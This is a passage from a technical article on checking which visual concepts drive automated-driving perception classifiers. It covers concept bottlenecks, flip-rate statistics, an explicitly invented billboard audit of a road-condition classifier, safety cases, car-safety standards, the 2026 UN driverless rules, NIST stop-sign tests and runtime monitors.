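- Sufficiency: h<sub>0</sub> plus the Δ<sub>j</sub> of all the concepts present should equal the correct output.
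- Independence: the output with all concepts at their actual values should equal h<sub>0</sub> plus the sum of every Δ<sub>j</sub>.

For example, suppose a sheen on the road raises "wet" by 2 on its own and spray raises it by 1 on its own. Together they should raise it by 3, so if they raise it by 5, the independence term penalises the extra 2. An optional fourth term requires each present concept to have at least an equal share of the effect.

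The necessity condition seems unsuitable for some classifiers. When the road is dry, adding snow to the concept values should change the answer to "snow", but the condition penalises that change. A developer would have to give the condition a low weight or restrict it to concepts that should not affect the answer.

To evaluate the method, Rountree and colleagues swapped concept values between similar test inputs with different labels, then measured how much each concept changed the output. In the bird test, they set concept values to zero instead. The table shows the share of the total effect that came from concepts labelled present.

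| Task | CCW-Net | Same architecture without the extra penalties | Earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft control | 94.5% | 88.1% | 50.0% (CW-Net) |
| Driving game | 89.8% | 87.5% | 33.1% (CW-Net) |
| Bird species | Not tested | 91.3% | 41.6% (standard bottleneck) |

Two of the four concepts are present at any time in the aircraft task, and one of the three is present in the driving game. CW-Net's shares are therefore what one would expect if the effect were spread evenly over all concepts, present or not. It predicted the concepts with at least 90% accuracy in both tasks. These tests didn't use Motional's planner, so they don't show how much of the effect came from the concepts that planner displayed. They show that a model can pass every decision through a concept layer, predict the concepts well and still give a misleading explanation.

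Most of CCW-Net's improvement comes from its architecture. The extra penalties add 6.4 points in aircraft control and 2.3 in the driving game, and the uncertainty ranges with and without them overlap in both. CCW-Net imitated the expert's actions less accurately in the driving game, with an error of 0.0419, about 28 times CW-Net's 0.0015. Both models still completed the task, judging by visual inspection.

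In further tests on aircraft control, 10% label noise lowered the share from present concepts from 97.3% to 71.6%, while concept accuracy barely changed. Sign datasets that label concepts by class may have the same problem, because an image whose symbol is hidden is still labelled as showing it. Labelling only a tenth of the data lowered the share much less, to 93.3%. Removing one of the four aircraft concepts left the share between 79.9% and 94.6%.

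The measurement covers the path from concepts to output, and Rountree and colleagues make no claim about what in the input produces a concept. If a billboard could change the direction of the vector named "dark sky", and the answer depended on that direction, "dark sky" would still get credit for the whole effect. Using one number per concept leaves less room for this and needn't lower the measured share. The 89.8% in the driving game came from a version with one number per concept, while the version with 16 reached 75.3%.

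### Choosing between a bottleneck and tests of a finished model

| | Concept bottleneck | Tests of a finished classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Which classifiers | Only those that the developer can train or modify | Any, including one from a supplier |
| Main cost | Concept labels for the training images | Edited image pairs or sets of concept images |
| Accuracy | 97.34% on GTSRB, against 99.06% for an ordinary network | Unchanged |
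| From concepts to answer | Exact, and open to a complete check if the list is short | An estimate with sampling error |
| From image to concepts | Needs a separate test of each detector | Edited images test the whole path at once |

The amount of labelling depends on the task. For signs, the concepts are set once for each class, so 43 classes and 43 concepts require only 1,849 yes-or-no entries. Road conditions vary from image to image, so each image needs its own labels. For a dataset the size of the one from New York's roadside cameras, with about 22,000 images, six concepts would require about 132,000 labels.

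A bottleneck makes the most sense for traffic signs, because the concepts define the classes and a missed symbol can explain an error. The developer still has to weigh the extra errors against easier fault-finding. For lighting and road condition, the concepts are harder to define and label. The most likely fault is a concept detector that responds to something incidental, and a bottleneck doesn't explain how its detectors work. Testing a finished classifier with edited images is probably the better first step for those tasks.

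Some developers may want to let the more accurate ordinary network control the car and run a bottleneck beside it. Disagreements between the two can flag difficult images. But the bottleneck's concepts explain only its own answer, so the ordinary network still needs the full set of tests.

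## Turning the measurements into a pass or a fail

An assessor who has influence scores, flip rates and results for each group of images still needs a rule for turning them into a pass or a fail. No published audit seems to cover lighting, road condition and traffic signs together. The closest work is *C-DFF* and a longer study from the same group. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) examines models for steering, drivable area and lane lines. The audit in this section is therefore invented, including all its numbers. It tests how a road-condition classifier chooses between "wet" and "dry".

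### The plan and its limits

Before anyone runs the classifier on the test images, the assessor and the developer agree on this requirement:

> By day, at dusk and at night, the choice between "wet" and "dry" shall depend mainly on reflections from the road surface. Billboards shall not change it.

They also agree on two criteria, which the classifier has to meet separately by day, at dusk and at night:

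- **Influence:** Surface reflection outweighs all the incidental concepts together by more than 0.5 points in the lead of "wet" over "dry", even at the low end of the 95% confidence interval.
- **Billboards:** With 95% confidence, removing a billboard changes fewer than 1% of the answers.

The 1% comes from the hazard analysis. Suppose that classifying a wet road as "dry" leads to dangerously late braking in 1 of 1,000 cases, and that the developer tolerates one such event from this cause per 100,000 stretches of wet road. The classifier may then make this mistake on at most 1 stretch in 100. Agreeing on the limit in advance matters because engineers who had already seen a flip rate of 2% could probably find an argument for tolerating it.

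Setting the limit at a percentile of earlier scores is easier, but it has no such link to harm. If a company's last 20 classifiers had flip rates between 4% and 9%, a limit at the 90th percentile would pass about 18 of them, even though all 20 exceed 1%. *C-DFF* sets its thresholds this way and states that they are not safety guarantees.

Safaei and colleagues' results show how lenient such a limit can be. They compared ten image generators that produce synthetic versions of real driving scenes. The main test measured whether the steering model used the same parts of the real and synthetic images. All 12 of one generator's images failed a separate check, yet 61.5% of its pairs passed the main test with the limit at the 75th percentile, and 91.7% passed with the limit at the 95th. A bad image doesn't prove that the steering model used different evidence, but a 91.7% pass rate clearly doesn't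 show that the generator works well.

The plan must also specify how many times to repeat each measurement. According to *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025), the same model and concept can have a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. With a limit of 0.6, the verdict would depend on the run. More images make the concept vector steadier, but the score may keep varying because it counts only the sign of each derivative. If many derivatives are close to zero, a tiny turn of the vector can reverse their signs. *α-TCAV* (2026) also links the problem to this all-or-nothing count. The influence criterion therefore uses the size of the influence, averaged over 50 vectors trained with different comparison images.

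### How many image pairs the limit requires

If the true flip rate is p, the chance of seeing no flips in n independent pairs is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup> ≈ 3/n.

If 1,000 pairs produce no flips, the flip rate is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 with the same confidence requires about 300,000 pairs without a flip. If someone spends a minute checking each edited image, that takes 5,000 hours.

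To show that the rate is below 1%, 299 pairs are enough if none of them flips, but a single flip would then fail the classifier. The assessor instead plans 1,000 pairs for each light condition, which allows up to four flips:

| Flips in 1,000 pairs | 95% upper bound on the flip rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% |
| 1 | 0.47% |
| 3 | 0.77% |
| 4 | 0.91% |
| 5 | 1.05% |

Even so, the test can fail a classifier that meets the limit. A classifier with a true flip rate of 0.2% has about a 95% chance of passing in a given light condition, but at 0.5% the chance is only 44%. A developer who expects a rate near the limit should test more pairs.

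Existing datasets quickly run out of images when engineers split them into groups. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) counts 286 rainy night images and 7 foggy night images in the validation part of BDD100K. Even if every one of them contained a billboard and no answer changed, the bounds would be 1.04% for the rainy images, just above the limit, and 35% for the foggy ones, which is too high to be useful.

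#### Frames from the same video

The formula assumes independent pairs, and neighbouring video frames are not independent. Twenty frames from one second of driving show the same billboard beside the same road, so the classifier will usually respond to all of them in the same way. If n frames come from clips of m frames each, and ρ is the correlation between results within a clip, the frames are worth roughly

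n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 50 clips of 20 frames and a correlation of 0.8, 1,000 frames are worth about 62. The bound for no flips is then nearly 5% instead of 0.3%.

Published work has this problem too. The 2,126 pairs in *C-DFF* come from only five driving sequences. Safaei and colleagues had 96 pairs for each of ten generators, or 960 results per tested model. An earlier analysis treated these as 960 independent observations and overstated the findings' significance, so they stopped relying on it. They now keep all ten results for a real image together when they estimate uncertainty. The 96 real images come from only three sequences, which limits what they can show about other roads. The assessor of the road-condition classifier avoids the problem by using one photograph per street.

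### The results

The assessor collects photographs of wet and dry streets that the developer has never used, each showing a billboard. At night a wet road may reflect the billboard, and that reflection is valid evidence of water. The assessor leaves out photographs with a visible reflection so that removing the billboard doesn't affect the evidence on the road. As a control, the assessor also makes a sham edit to each photograph by repainting a patch of wall.

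| | Day | Dusk | Night | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence of surface reflection | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Influence of incidental concepts | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Difference, low end of the interval | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Image pairs | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Flips after removing the billboard | 1 | 3 | 14 | 18 |
| 95% upper bound on the flip rate | 0.47% | 0.77% | 2.2% | 0.89% |
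| Flips after the sham edit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Over all 3,000 pairs, the classifier meets both criteria. It still fails, because the plan requires a pass in every light condition and the classifier's flip rate at night could be more than twice the limit.

The sham edit makes it unlikely that repainting caused the night flips. Suppose that 13 night photographs flipped only when the billboard disappeared, 1 flipped only after the sham edit, and 1 flipped both times. If the two edits had the same effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about twice in 1,000 tests.

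In 12 of the 14 flips, the road was wet and the answer changed from "wet" to "dry" when the billboard disappeared. The classifier needed the billboard to recognise these wet roads, so it will probably miss some wet country roads at night.

It is hard to predict which group will fail. Yu and colleagues' object detector did worse outside daytime, but *WILDS* (2020) found slightly better results on BDD100K's non-daytime images than on a mixture of daytime and non-daytime images. The network in *WILDS* only had to recognise which of nine types of object were present. The paper's explanation is that recognising a car's tail lights at night is probably easier than drawing an accurate box around the car.

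### False alarms from testing many concepts

The three light conditions need no statistical correction, because the classifier has to pass in all of them. If its night flip rate is above the limit, it has at most a 5% chance of passing at night, and good results by day can't raise that chance. But the extra tests make it harder for a good classifier to pass. With a true flip rate of 0.2% in every condition, its chance of passing the billboard criterion falls from 95% to about 85%.

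A search for unlisted concepts is different because one positive result is enough to report a fault. Suppose the assessor also tests 20 concepts, such as bus shelters and parked vans, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If none of them influences the classifier and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64%.

Holm's correction keeps this chance at 5%. The assessor sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/20 = 0.0025, the next with 0.05/19 ≈ 0.0026, and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its limit. If the three smallest are 0.0004, 0.012 and 0.03, only the first counts as a finding. Safaei and colleagues used this correction when they compared nine specially trained generators with an ordinary one. They found no significant improvement in how well the tested models' evidence matched.

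The correction also makes real faults easier to miss. The assessor has not shown that the concepts with p-values of 0.012 and 0.03 are harmless, so they should go into the next test with new images.

### When the methods disagree

At night, the invented classifier passes on influence but fails on billboards. These results can both be correct, because most wet roads in the photographs have a strong sheen, which gives surface reflection a high average influence. Where the sheen is weak, a billboard can change the classifier's answer. The assessor can test this explanation by sorting the night photographs by the strength of the sheen. If 11 of the 14 flips occur in the 150 photographs with the weakest sheen, the flip rate there is about 7%, and the developer can look for the fault in how the classifier handles weak sheen.

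Other disagreements have other likely causes:

| Concept score for billboards | Edited images | Possible causes | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Few flips | The vector also represents something else, such as darkness, or the influence is too small to change the answer | Retrain the vector on matched images and measure the change in the lead |
| Low | Many flips | The average hides a group of images, the vector misses part of the concept, or the edit left traces | Split the results by group and compare them with the sham edit |
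| Varies between runs | Few flips | There are too few concept images, or many derivatives are close to zero | Add images and report the size of the influence |

*Probing the Probes* (2025) finds that vectors often represent something else even when the separator is accurate.

Two methods of the same kind can also disagree. Safaei and colleagues measured differences in evidence between real and synthetic images in two ways, using a search like that in *C-DFF* and the output's gradient with respect to each pixel. For drivable area, the two methods ranked the image pairs similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.87 (1 means the same order). For steering and lane lines, the correlations were only 0.13 and 0.11. An assessor's verdict on the steering model could therefore depend on which method they used.

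Edited images should get more weight when the controls are clean, because they show the classifier's actual answer. But a good result from one method shouldn't cancel a bad result from the other, so the plan should require a pass on both methods and a written explanation for any disagreement.

Trying the methods on a model with a known fault also helps. Safaei and colleagues retrained two copies of their steering network on images with a small patch in one corner. For one copy, the patch's brightness indicated the correct steering angle. For the other, it carried no useful information, so that copy still had to use the road. They then set the patch in 60 new frames to match the original network's answer. Both copies agreed with the original equally well, so comparing outputs could not distinguish them.

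The maps of decisive pixels distinguished the two copies. For the copy that relied on the patch, the maps put 3.5 times as much weight on the patch as an even spread would, compared with 0.7 times for the other copy. This is good evidence that the method can detect a strong, localised shortcut in a steering model. A similar control did not work for the drivable-area and lane-line models, so there is less reason to trust a result that finds no shortcut in those models. For the road-condition audit, the assessor could train a copy that relies on billboards and check that it fails both criteria.

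### What human reviewers can judge

A person usually has to approve the result. Schwalbe (2022) notes in *Concept Embedding Analysis* that manual inspection is an important safety measure under ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles. But people may not interpret concept explanations the way the designers expect.

In *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, Müller (2025) asked 33 people without professional railway experience to judge a simulated AI. In each of 60 trials, the AI classified a scene near railway tracks as dangerous or not. Participants then saw five image snippets that supposedly showed what the AI had recognised, and rated its performance from 0 to 100. The examples in the table are for a scene in which someone walks on the tracks.

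| Type of explanation | What the five snippets show | Average rating, all scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | People walking on tracks | 62.8 |
| Generalised | People on tracks, doing various things | 54.8 |
| Wrong action | People standing on tracks | 56.6 |
| Wrong relation to the tracks | People walking, on or off the tracks | 39.9 |
| Irrelevant | People in blue jeans | 31.9 |

Participants clearly noticed when the snippets lost the relation to the tracks, which matters most for danger. However, they rated sensible generalisations no higher than snippets that consistently got the action wrong. Müller had expected generalisations to do as well as precise explanations, because they might show that the AI had recognised what makes the scene dangerous. A reviewer of the road-condition classifier might similarly fail to tell a concept that covers many kinds of wet road from one that is consistently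 wrong about a seemingly minor detail.

The ratings also depended strongly on whether participants agreed with the AI's decision. When they agreed, irrelevant snippets averaged 44.3 for "dangerous" and 50.5 for "not dangerous". When they disagreed, even precise snippets averaged 40.7 and 33.1. Participants thus rated the simulated AI higher when its answer seemed right but its explanation was irrelevant than when its answer seemed wrong but its explanation fit. The instructions allowed them to consider both the decision and the explanation, so this wasn't carelessness. But it makes a single overall rating a poor way to detect a classifier that is right for the wrong reason.

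Müller made the snippets by hand and used no real AI, and trained assessors may do better than novices. Still, a few precautions take little effort. Reviewers can judge the concepts before seeing the classifier's answer and respond to specific questions, such as "Do all these images show water on the road?" The assessor can also mix in deliberately wrong explanations and record how many each reviewer catches. It seems sensible to let reviewers reject a classifier that met the numerical criteria, but not approve one that failed them.

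### Repairing the classifier and testing it again

The developer of the failed classifier checks the training data and finds that most wet night images came from city centres, while most dry ones came from motorways without advertising. The obvious fix is to collect wet and dry night images both with and without billboards, so that billboards no longer predict the label, and retrain the classifier. The developer could also retrain on images that break the rules, although Dankworth and colleagues' control images helped nearly as much.

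Some repair methods instead find the direction in the activations that represents billboards and suppress it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that the examples used to find such a direction usually have to come from a single class. The developer could use images of wet roads with and without billboards. Otherwise the direction could mix billboards with wetness, and suppressing it would also remove evidence of wetness, which the classifier should use.

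The developer can also narrow the operational design domain (ODD). Excluding only wet roads at night would require the car to detect that the road is wet, which this classifier failed to do. The developer would have to exclude night altogether, which the car can identify from a clock and its position, or add an independent sensor for water. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) points out that engineers derive requirements, test scenarios and risk analyses from the ODD, so they have to revise these as well.

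#### Why the second audit needs new images

After a repair, the old test images are no longer a fair test, because the developer has seen which ones failed and chosen a repair that works on them. A classifier can pass those 14 photographs and still miss wet roads elsewhere. The new photographs should come from new streets, just as *Road Surface Condition Detection with Machine Learning* tests its models on camera sites that were not used in training. Pairs of traffic scenes that differ in only one visual concept are hard to find, and Theodoridis and colleagues found no existing dataset of them.

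Repeated attempts make it more likely that a faulty version will pass, even if each attempt is tested on new images. If ten faulty versions each have a 5% chance of passing an independent test, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The developer should report every attempt, and the assessor should demand stronger evidence after several failures. The second audit also has to include day and dusk, because retraining changes the whole network.

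#### How tuning can hide the fault

If a developer adds the influence score to the training objective, the network could learn to lower the score without relying less on the concept. Suppose a layer has two activations, the billboard vector is (1, 0), adding a billboard shifts the activations by (2, 0), and the gradient of the lead is (0.8, 0). The billboard then changes the lead by 1.6. After training with the old vector, a billboard might instead shift the activations by (0, 2), and the gradient might be (0, 0.8). The derivative along the old vector would then be zero, but the billboard would still change the lead by 1.6.

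Recomputing the vector from the new network's activations would reveal this. Tuning on edited images has a similar weakness, because the network may learn to ignore billboards only when it detects traces of the editing software. The assessor should therefore withhold at least one test from the developer, such as image pairs made with different software or photographs of real digital billboards before and after they switch off.

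Safaei and colleagues report a mild version of this problem. They trained some of their generators with a penalty on evidence from sky, vegetation, buildings and terrain, and they acknowledge that the concept changes they later measured partly reflect that penalty. They recommend repeating the checks after any such adjustment. They let a bad score block the use of simulated evidence, but they treat a good score as removing only one of several concerns.

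In the invented case, the assessor recomputes the vectors and tests the retrained classifier on 3,000 new pairs. The classifier meets the influence criterion in all three light conditions, and removing billboards changes 2 answers by day, 2 at dusk and 3 at night. The largest upper bound on the rate of changed answers is 0.77%, so the classifier passes. The assessor records the exact version of the network, the images, the editing settings and the earlier failure. The pass covers only ordinary roadside billboards, because the test included no advertisements on trucks and none designed to deceive the classifier.

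## What a passed check shows about safety on the road

The retrained road-condition classifier passed its audit, but a car that uses it can still crash on a wet road. The classifier may be wrong for some other reason, or another part of the car may fail. Developers therefore use a result like this as one piece of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context.

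### From the audit to a claim about the car

Many developers draw their safety cases as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) uses GSN for neural networks. In GSN, a goal is a claim, and a strategy explains how smaller goals together support a larger one. A solution is the evidence for a goal. Context and assumptions limit what a goal covers, and an undeveloped goal is a claim that still lacks an argument.

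For the invented road-condition classifier, the top goal might be "The car brakes in time on wet roads in its operational design domain (ODD)". The strategy is to argue about three smaller goals:

| Goal | Solution |
|---|---|
| The classifier rarely labels a wet road "dry" | Accuracy on labelled photographs and test drives |
| Its choice depends mainly on surface reflection, and billboards do not change it | The concept audit |
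| The car still brakes safely when the label is wrong | Braking tests with deliberately false labels |

The audit directly supports only the goal about surface reflection and billboards. It also gives more reason to expect a low error rate on roads that the accuracy tests left out, because a classifier that ignores billboards should not fail just because a road has none.

Even this limited support needs several assumptions:

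- The list of concepts includes everything that could strongly influence the answer.
- The photographs represent the wet and dry roads on which the car will drive.
- The edits changed the billboards and nothing else that matters.
- The car runs the audited version of the network, with the same kind of camera and image processing.

The method also needs a justification. Schwalbe's slides *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD* (2023) list three conditions for a method of gathering evidence: it must measure what the claim needs, people must know that it works, and engineers must apply it correctly. For the audit, a planted billboard fault can show that the method works, and sham edits can show that the engineers applied it correctly. Whether dominance is the right thing to measure depends on the requirement, so the safety case should explain why each concept is required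 or forbidden.

### What the car-safety standards cover

ISO 26262 deals with hazards from malfunctions in a car's electrical and electronic systems. A memory fault that changed "wet" to "dry" would be a typical case. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation occurs and how well a driver could control it. These ratings determine how strict the safety measures have to be.

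The billboard classifier has no such fault, because its hardware and software work as its developers built them. Its problem falls under ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, for example because a sensor or learned model performs poorly in some surroundings. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, neither standard explicitly mentions deep neural networks.

ISO/PAS 8800 deals with AI in road vehicles. Pavlitska and colleagues consider it the most comprehensive guidance on the risks of machine learning, and report that it recommends redundancy, robustness testing and more varied training data. In their text, they list explainability among the shortcomings it addresses, but they don't mark explainability for it in their comparison table. They do mark it for UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous vehicles that requires developers to justify their safety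 claims rigorously.

Nothing in this comparison requires measuring which concepts influence a classifier. In their own hazard analysis, Pavlitska and colleagues conclude from the lack of explainability that engineers should have a broader ability to monitor and trace perception failures. A concept check could help with tracing, since it can connect missed wet roads to missing billboards, but it does not monitor failures once the car is on the road.

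### The rules on automated driving in 2026

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two parallel texts. Countries incorporate the first, the Global Technical Regulation, into their own law, and either manufacturers certify their own systems or national authorities approve them, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article from AUTOCRYPT, a supplier to the car industry. Under the second, UN Regulation No. 185, countries recognise each other's approvals.

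New global rules for driverless vehicles require manufacturers to have an audited safety management system and to show that their test environments are credible and that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The system must drive at least as well as a competent human, and manufacturers must monitor and report its performance after release. UN News expected the rules to enter into force about a month after adoption.

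These rules let the manufacturer choose much of the evidence. The drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a March 2026 session report in GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle regulations. The law firm Sidley also notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft set no single performance limit.

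Neither UN News nor AUTOCRYPT mentions a duty to show what a perception model relies on, but the rules may still contain one. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2025) lists a clarification about the use of artificial intelligence among the papers related to the draft. Guidance on suitable evidence was unfinished in spring 2026, and its drafters planned to submit a revised version that September, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). National law may add other duties. Pavlitska and colleagues, for example, describe the EU AI Act as setting only high-level requirements for transparency, robustness and human oversight in high-risk uses such as automated driving.

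On a cautious reading, a developer may include a concept check in the safety case, but should not expect an authority to ask for one or to accept it in place of driving tests. If the check uses simulated images, the developer should also document the simulator's limits. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a June 2026 proposal that would require such documentation for every simulation toolchain.

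### When relying on the stop sign is not enough

Researchers at NIST, the US measurement institute, tested how late a car might recognise a stop sign. Their study, *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, used five publicly available object detectors trained on everyday photographs. In the CARLA simulator, a car approached the sign at 30 miles per hour, and at each distance the researchers averaged the detectors' probabilities for "stop sign". They counted the result as safe only if the average reached 0.75 before the car came within its stopping distance and did not fall below 0.75 afterwards.

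For a speed of s km/h, a reaction time of r seconds and a friction coefficient f between the tyres and the road, the study calculates the stopping distance in metres as

s × r / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f).

A car travelling at 30 miles per hour (48.29 km/h) covers 13.4 metres during a one-second reaction time. It then needs another 12.4 metres to stop on dry asphalt (friction coefficient 0.75), or about 26 metres in total. On wet asphalt (friction coefficient 0.25), the total is about 51 metres. The study used a limit of 25.55 metres in every simulated run, even in rain, so its results for rain understate the danger.

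The first set of tests combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four levels of obstruction, which gives 3<sup>5</sup> × 4 = 972 scenarios. Another 1,056 scenarios used harsher weather, more obstacles, and signs altered by graffiti, patches or changes in colour or contrast. The table shows some of the failures the study describes in detail.

| Scenario | Average probability at 25.55 m | Distance at which it settled above 0.75 |
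|---|---|---|
| Clear weather, parked ambulance partly hides the sign | About 0 | Below 13.55 m |
| Rain at night, same ambulance | About 0 | About 12.5 m |
| Heavy rain, fog and low sun, tree partly hides the sign | 0.70 | About 8 m |
| Altered sign, clear weather, high sun | 0.40 | About 8 m |
| Altered sign, sun ahead of the car | 0.40 | About 8 m |
| Altered sign, dense fog, low sun | 0.02 | 11 to 12 m |

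If the car in the first scenario reacts at 13.5 metres, it starts to brake just as it reaches the sign. A detector that relied entirely on the octagon and the word STOP could fail in the same way, because the ambulance hides part of both. That detector would score well on a concept check, but the car would still enter the junction.

The altered signs are a less clear-cut example. The researchers changed the sign's colour, contrast and texture, but did not measure which of these the detectors relied on. If a detector relied heavily on red, a check that treated colour, shape and word as separate concepts might have predicted the failure, but one that only compared "sign" with "billboard" would not have.

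The effect of glare is also hard to separate from that of the altered sign. With that sign, the average probability at the stopping distance was 0.40 both under a high sun and in the glare scenario, so the sign seems to cause most of the problem in the glare scenario. That scenario also placed the sun 10 degrees below the horizon, where a real sun could not shine into the camera. The evidence about fog and darkness is better. Across the first set of tests, the detectors' confidence varied most when dense fog was combined with a low sun.

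The researchers also recorded two approaches in a real car driven by a human, while a person stood partly in front of the sign. At 25 miles per hour, the average probability was near zero at the stopping distance of 19 metres and did not pass 0.75 until the car was about 13 metres away. At 10 miles per hour, it rose above 0.75 early, fell from about 0.85 to 0.15 when the car was 10 metres away, and recovered just before the stopping distance of 6 metres.

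Many scenarios had good results, but the study doesn't give the share that failed, so it can't show how often such failures would happen. The detectors were not a carmaker's own, and CARLA's images are not photorealistic and have no motion blur. Still, the real approaches had delays and drops in confidence similar to those in the simulated ones.

### Other failures that a pass leaves open

A classifier can also rely on a clearly visible sign and misclassify it. If it mistakes a speed limit of 20 for 70, nearly all of the influence may come from the digits, so the safety-relevant concepts dominate even though the answer is dangerous. The traffic-sign bottleneck that labelled a roadwork sign "yield" made this kind of error. Dominance measures which concepts influence an answer, not whether the answer is correct, so accuracy on each pair of similar signs must be tested separately.

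A concept that nobody listed may also strongly influence a classifier, as darkness appeared to do with Sagar and colleagues' robot. Even if an assessor searches for unlisted concepts, a pass covers only those the search could find.

#### Sensors, maps and the planner

Other systems in the car may correct a classifier's mistake. For example, a map can contain a stop sign that the camera misses. But the NIST researchers point out that maps may be out of date and don't include signs that appear unexpectedly at roadworks or on school buses. The car may also misjudge its position and look for the sign in the wrong place.

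A second sensor helps most when it fails for different reasons from the first. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss an obstacle once in 1,000 cases. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same obstacle once in a million cases. If a tenth of each sensor's misses come from heavy rain that makes both fail, they miss it together about once in 10,000 cases, 100 times as often. Zhao and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to work out how reliable each part must be for the whole system to be reliable enough, because difficult inputs tend to make several parts fail at once.

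Memory of earlier frames can also correct errors. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* includes a safety case for a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's tracker keeps a detected vehicle in memory for up to nine missed frames in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. The study puts the miss rate at 23% of frames under the conditions it allows. If misses were independent, 14 in a row would occur about once in 770 million sequences. But misses may not be independent, because a dark street stays dark for longer than 14 frames, which last only 1.4 seconds at the study's rate of 10 per second.

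The safety case avoids relying on independence by assuming that every missed stopped vehicle leads to a crash. With a stopped vehicle every 500 metres at 40 km/h, its bound is

0.23 × 0.0022 × 1 ≈ 0.0005 crashes per frame,

or about one crash every three and a quarter minutes. No carmaker could accept that as a safety claim. A useful bound needs evidence of how long misses last, and a concept check can help explain why they last. A missing billboard, for example, can mislead a lighting classifier for the whole length of a country road.

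The planner can also make a perception error worse. If the probability of a stop sign suddenly drops, as it did at 10 metres in one of the real approaches, the planner might stop braking. A false detection can make it brake unnecessarily, which endangers the traffic behind. The planner may fail even when perception is right, and then another system has to step in, as the emergency system did in the CW-Net test near a cyclist.

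#### Driving models without a separate classifier

An end-to-end driving model computes a path or a steering angle directly from camera images. It may never produce a label such as "wet" or "night" for engineers to check. They can still edit the images, but they have to measure how the path changes, as Panda and colleagues did with Alpamayo 1.

The requirement then has to be about driving. "Billboards shall not change the label" might become "Replacing an advertisement shall not move the planned path by more than 10 centimetres or change the planned speed by more than 1 km/h". These limits are harder to justify because a 10-centimetre shift may be harmless on an empty road but dangerous beside a cyclist. The required concepts are also harder to specify. For example, a red light should decide whether the car stops, except when the car needs to clear the lane for an ambulance. Driving tests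 avoid this difficulty by assessing what the car does. The UN rules apply to the whole driving system, so they cover cars with or without separate classifiers.

### Monitors for conditions that a check cannot cover

A runtime monitor operates while the car drives and warns when perception may be unreliable. The car can then slow down, rely more on other sensors or hand control to a driver.

The monitor in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* formed ten groups of driving conditions from about 6,100 BDD100K images and linked two of the groups to unreliable detection. One of the two represented dark, low-contrast images of city streets on clear nights. The researchers then excluded both groups from the operational design domain (ODD). A person can read and question an exclusion rule like this, which is an advantage over a black-box monitor.

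They compared it with other monitors on images from the remaining conditions. The figures are shares of all images.

| Monitor | Error, with a warning | Error, no warning | No error, but a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random warnings | 20.2% | 19.4% | 23.6% |
| Decision tree | 19.3% | 22.1% | 20.6% |
| Neural network | 3.3% | 44.2% | 5.0% |
| The readable monitor | 1.8% | 39.7% | 1.4% |

The paper's monitor caught the fewest errors, about 4%, although the paper claims that it increases safety more than existing monitors do. Its real advantage is rarely interrupting the car without cause. The paper's explanation is that little room for improvement remained after the exclusions, but nearly 40% of images still had an error without a warning. When the researchers counted only errors that could lead to a collision with a stopped car, their monitor caught none. The neural network caught about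 85% of these errors but gave false warnings on 77% of all images, which would make the driving function almost unusable.

A monitor can also check individual detections. In *Interpretable Model-Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors*, Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues cut out each object that a detector reports and pass it to a small concept bottleneck model, which classifies it using concepts such as head, arm and leg. If the detector reports a person but the model classifies the object as something else, the monitor raises an alarm. A filter in front of the model reduces the effects of lighting and colour. In simulated fog, the model recognised 85% of people with the filter and 35% without it.

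On KITTI driving images, the monitor at first caught only 1% of false pedestrian detections. After further training on the detector's mistakes, it caught 95%, and 72% of its alarms were correct. For cars, it caught 56%. These results are from 2023 and cover one detector and one dataset, which supplied both the extra training images and the test images. A more basic limit is that the monitor checks only the objects the detector reports, so it can't catch a pedestrian the detector misses.

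Some developers run several detectors and treat disagreement between them as a warning. In NIST's real approach at 25 miles per hour, all five detectors reported no stop sign at the stopping distance, so this kind of monitor would not have given a warning.

### Whether road performance should carry the argument

Many engineers would rather base the safety case on how often the system fails in use, and Zhao and colleagues roughly agree. They divide the claim "the network is sufficiently safe" into reliability and other properties, such as interpretability and robustness, but develop only the reliability part in detail. They leave interpretability as an undeveloped goal in their diagram, partly for lack of space.

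Their measure of reliability is the probability that the network gives a wrong answer on a randomly chosen input from its operation:

pfd = sum over all inputs x of (1 if the answer for x is wrong, otherwise 0) × O(x).

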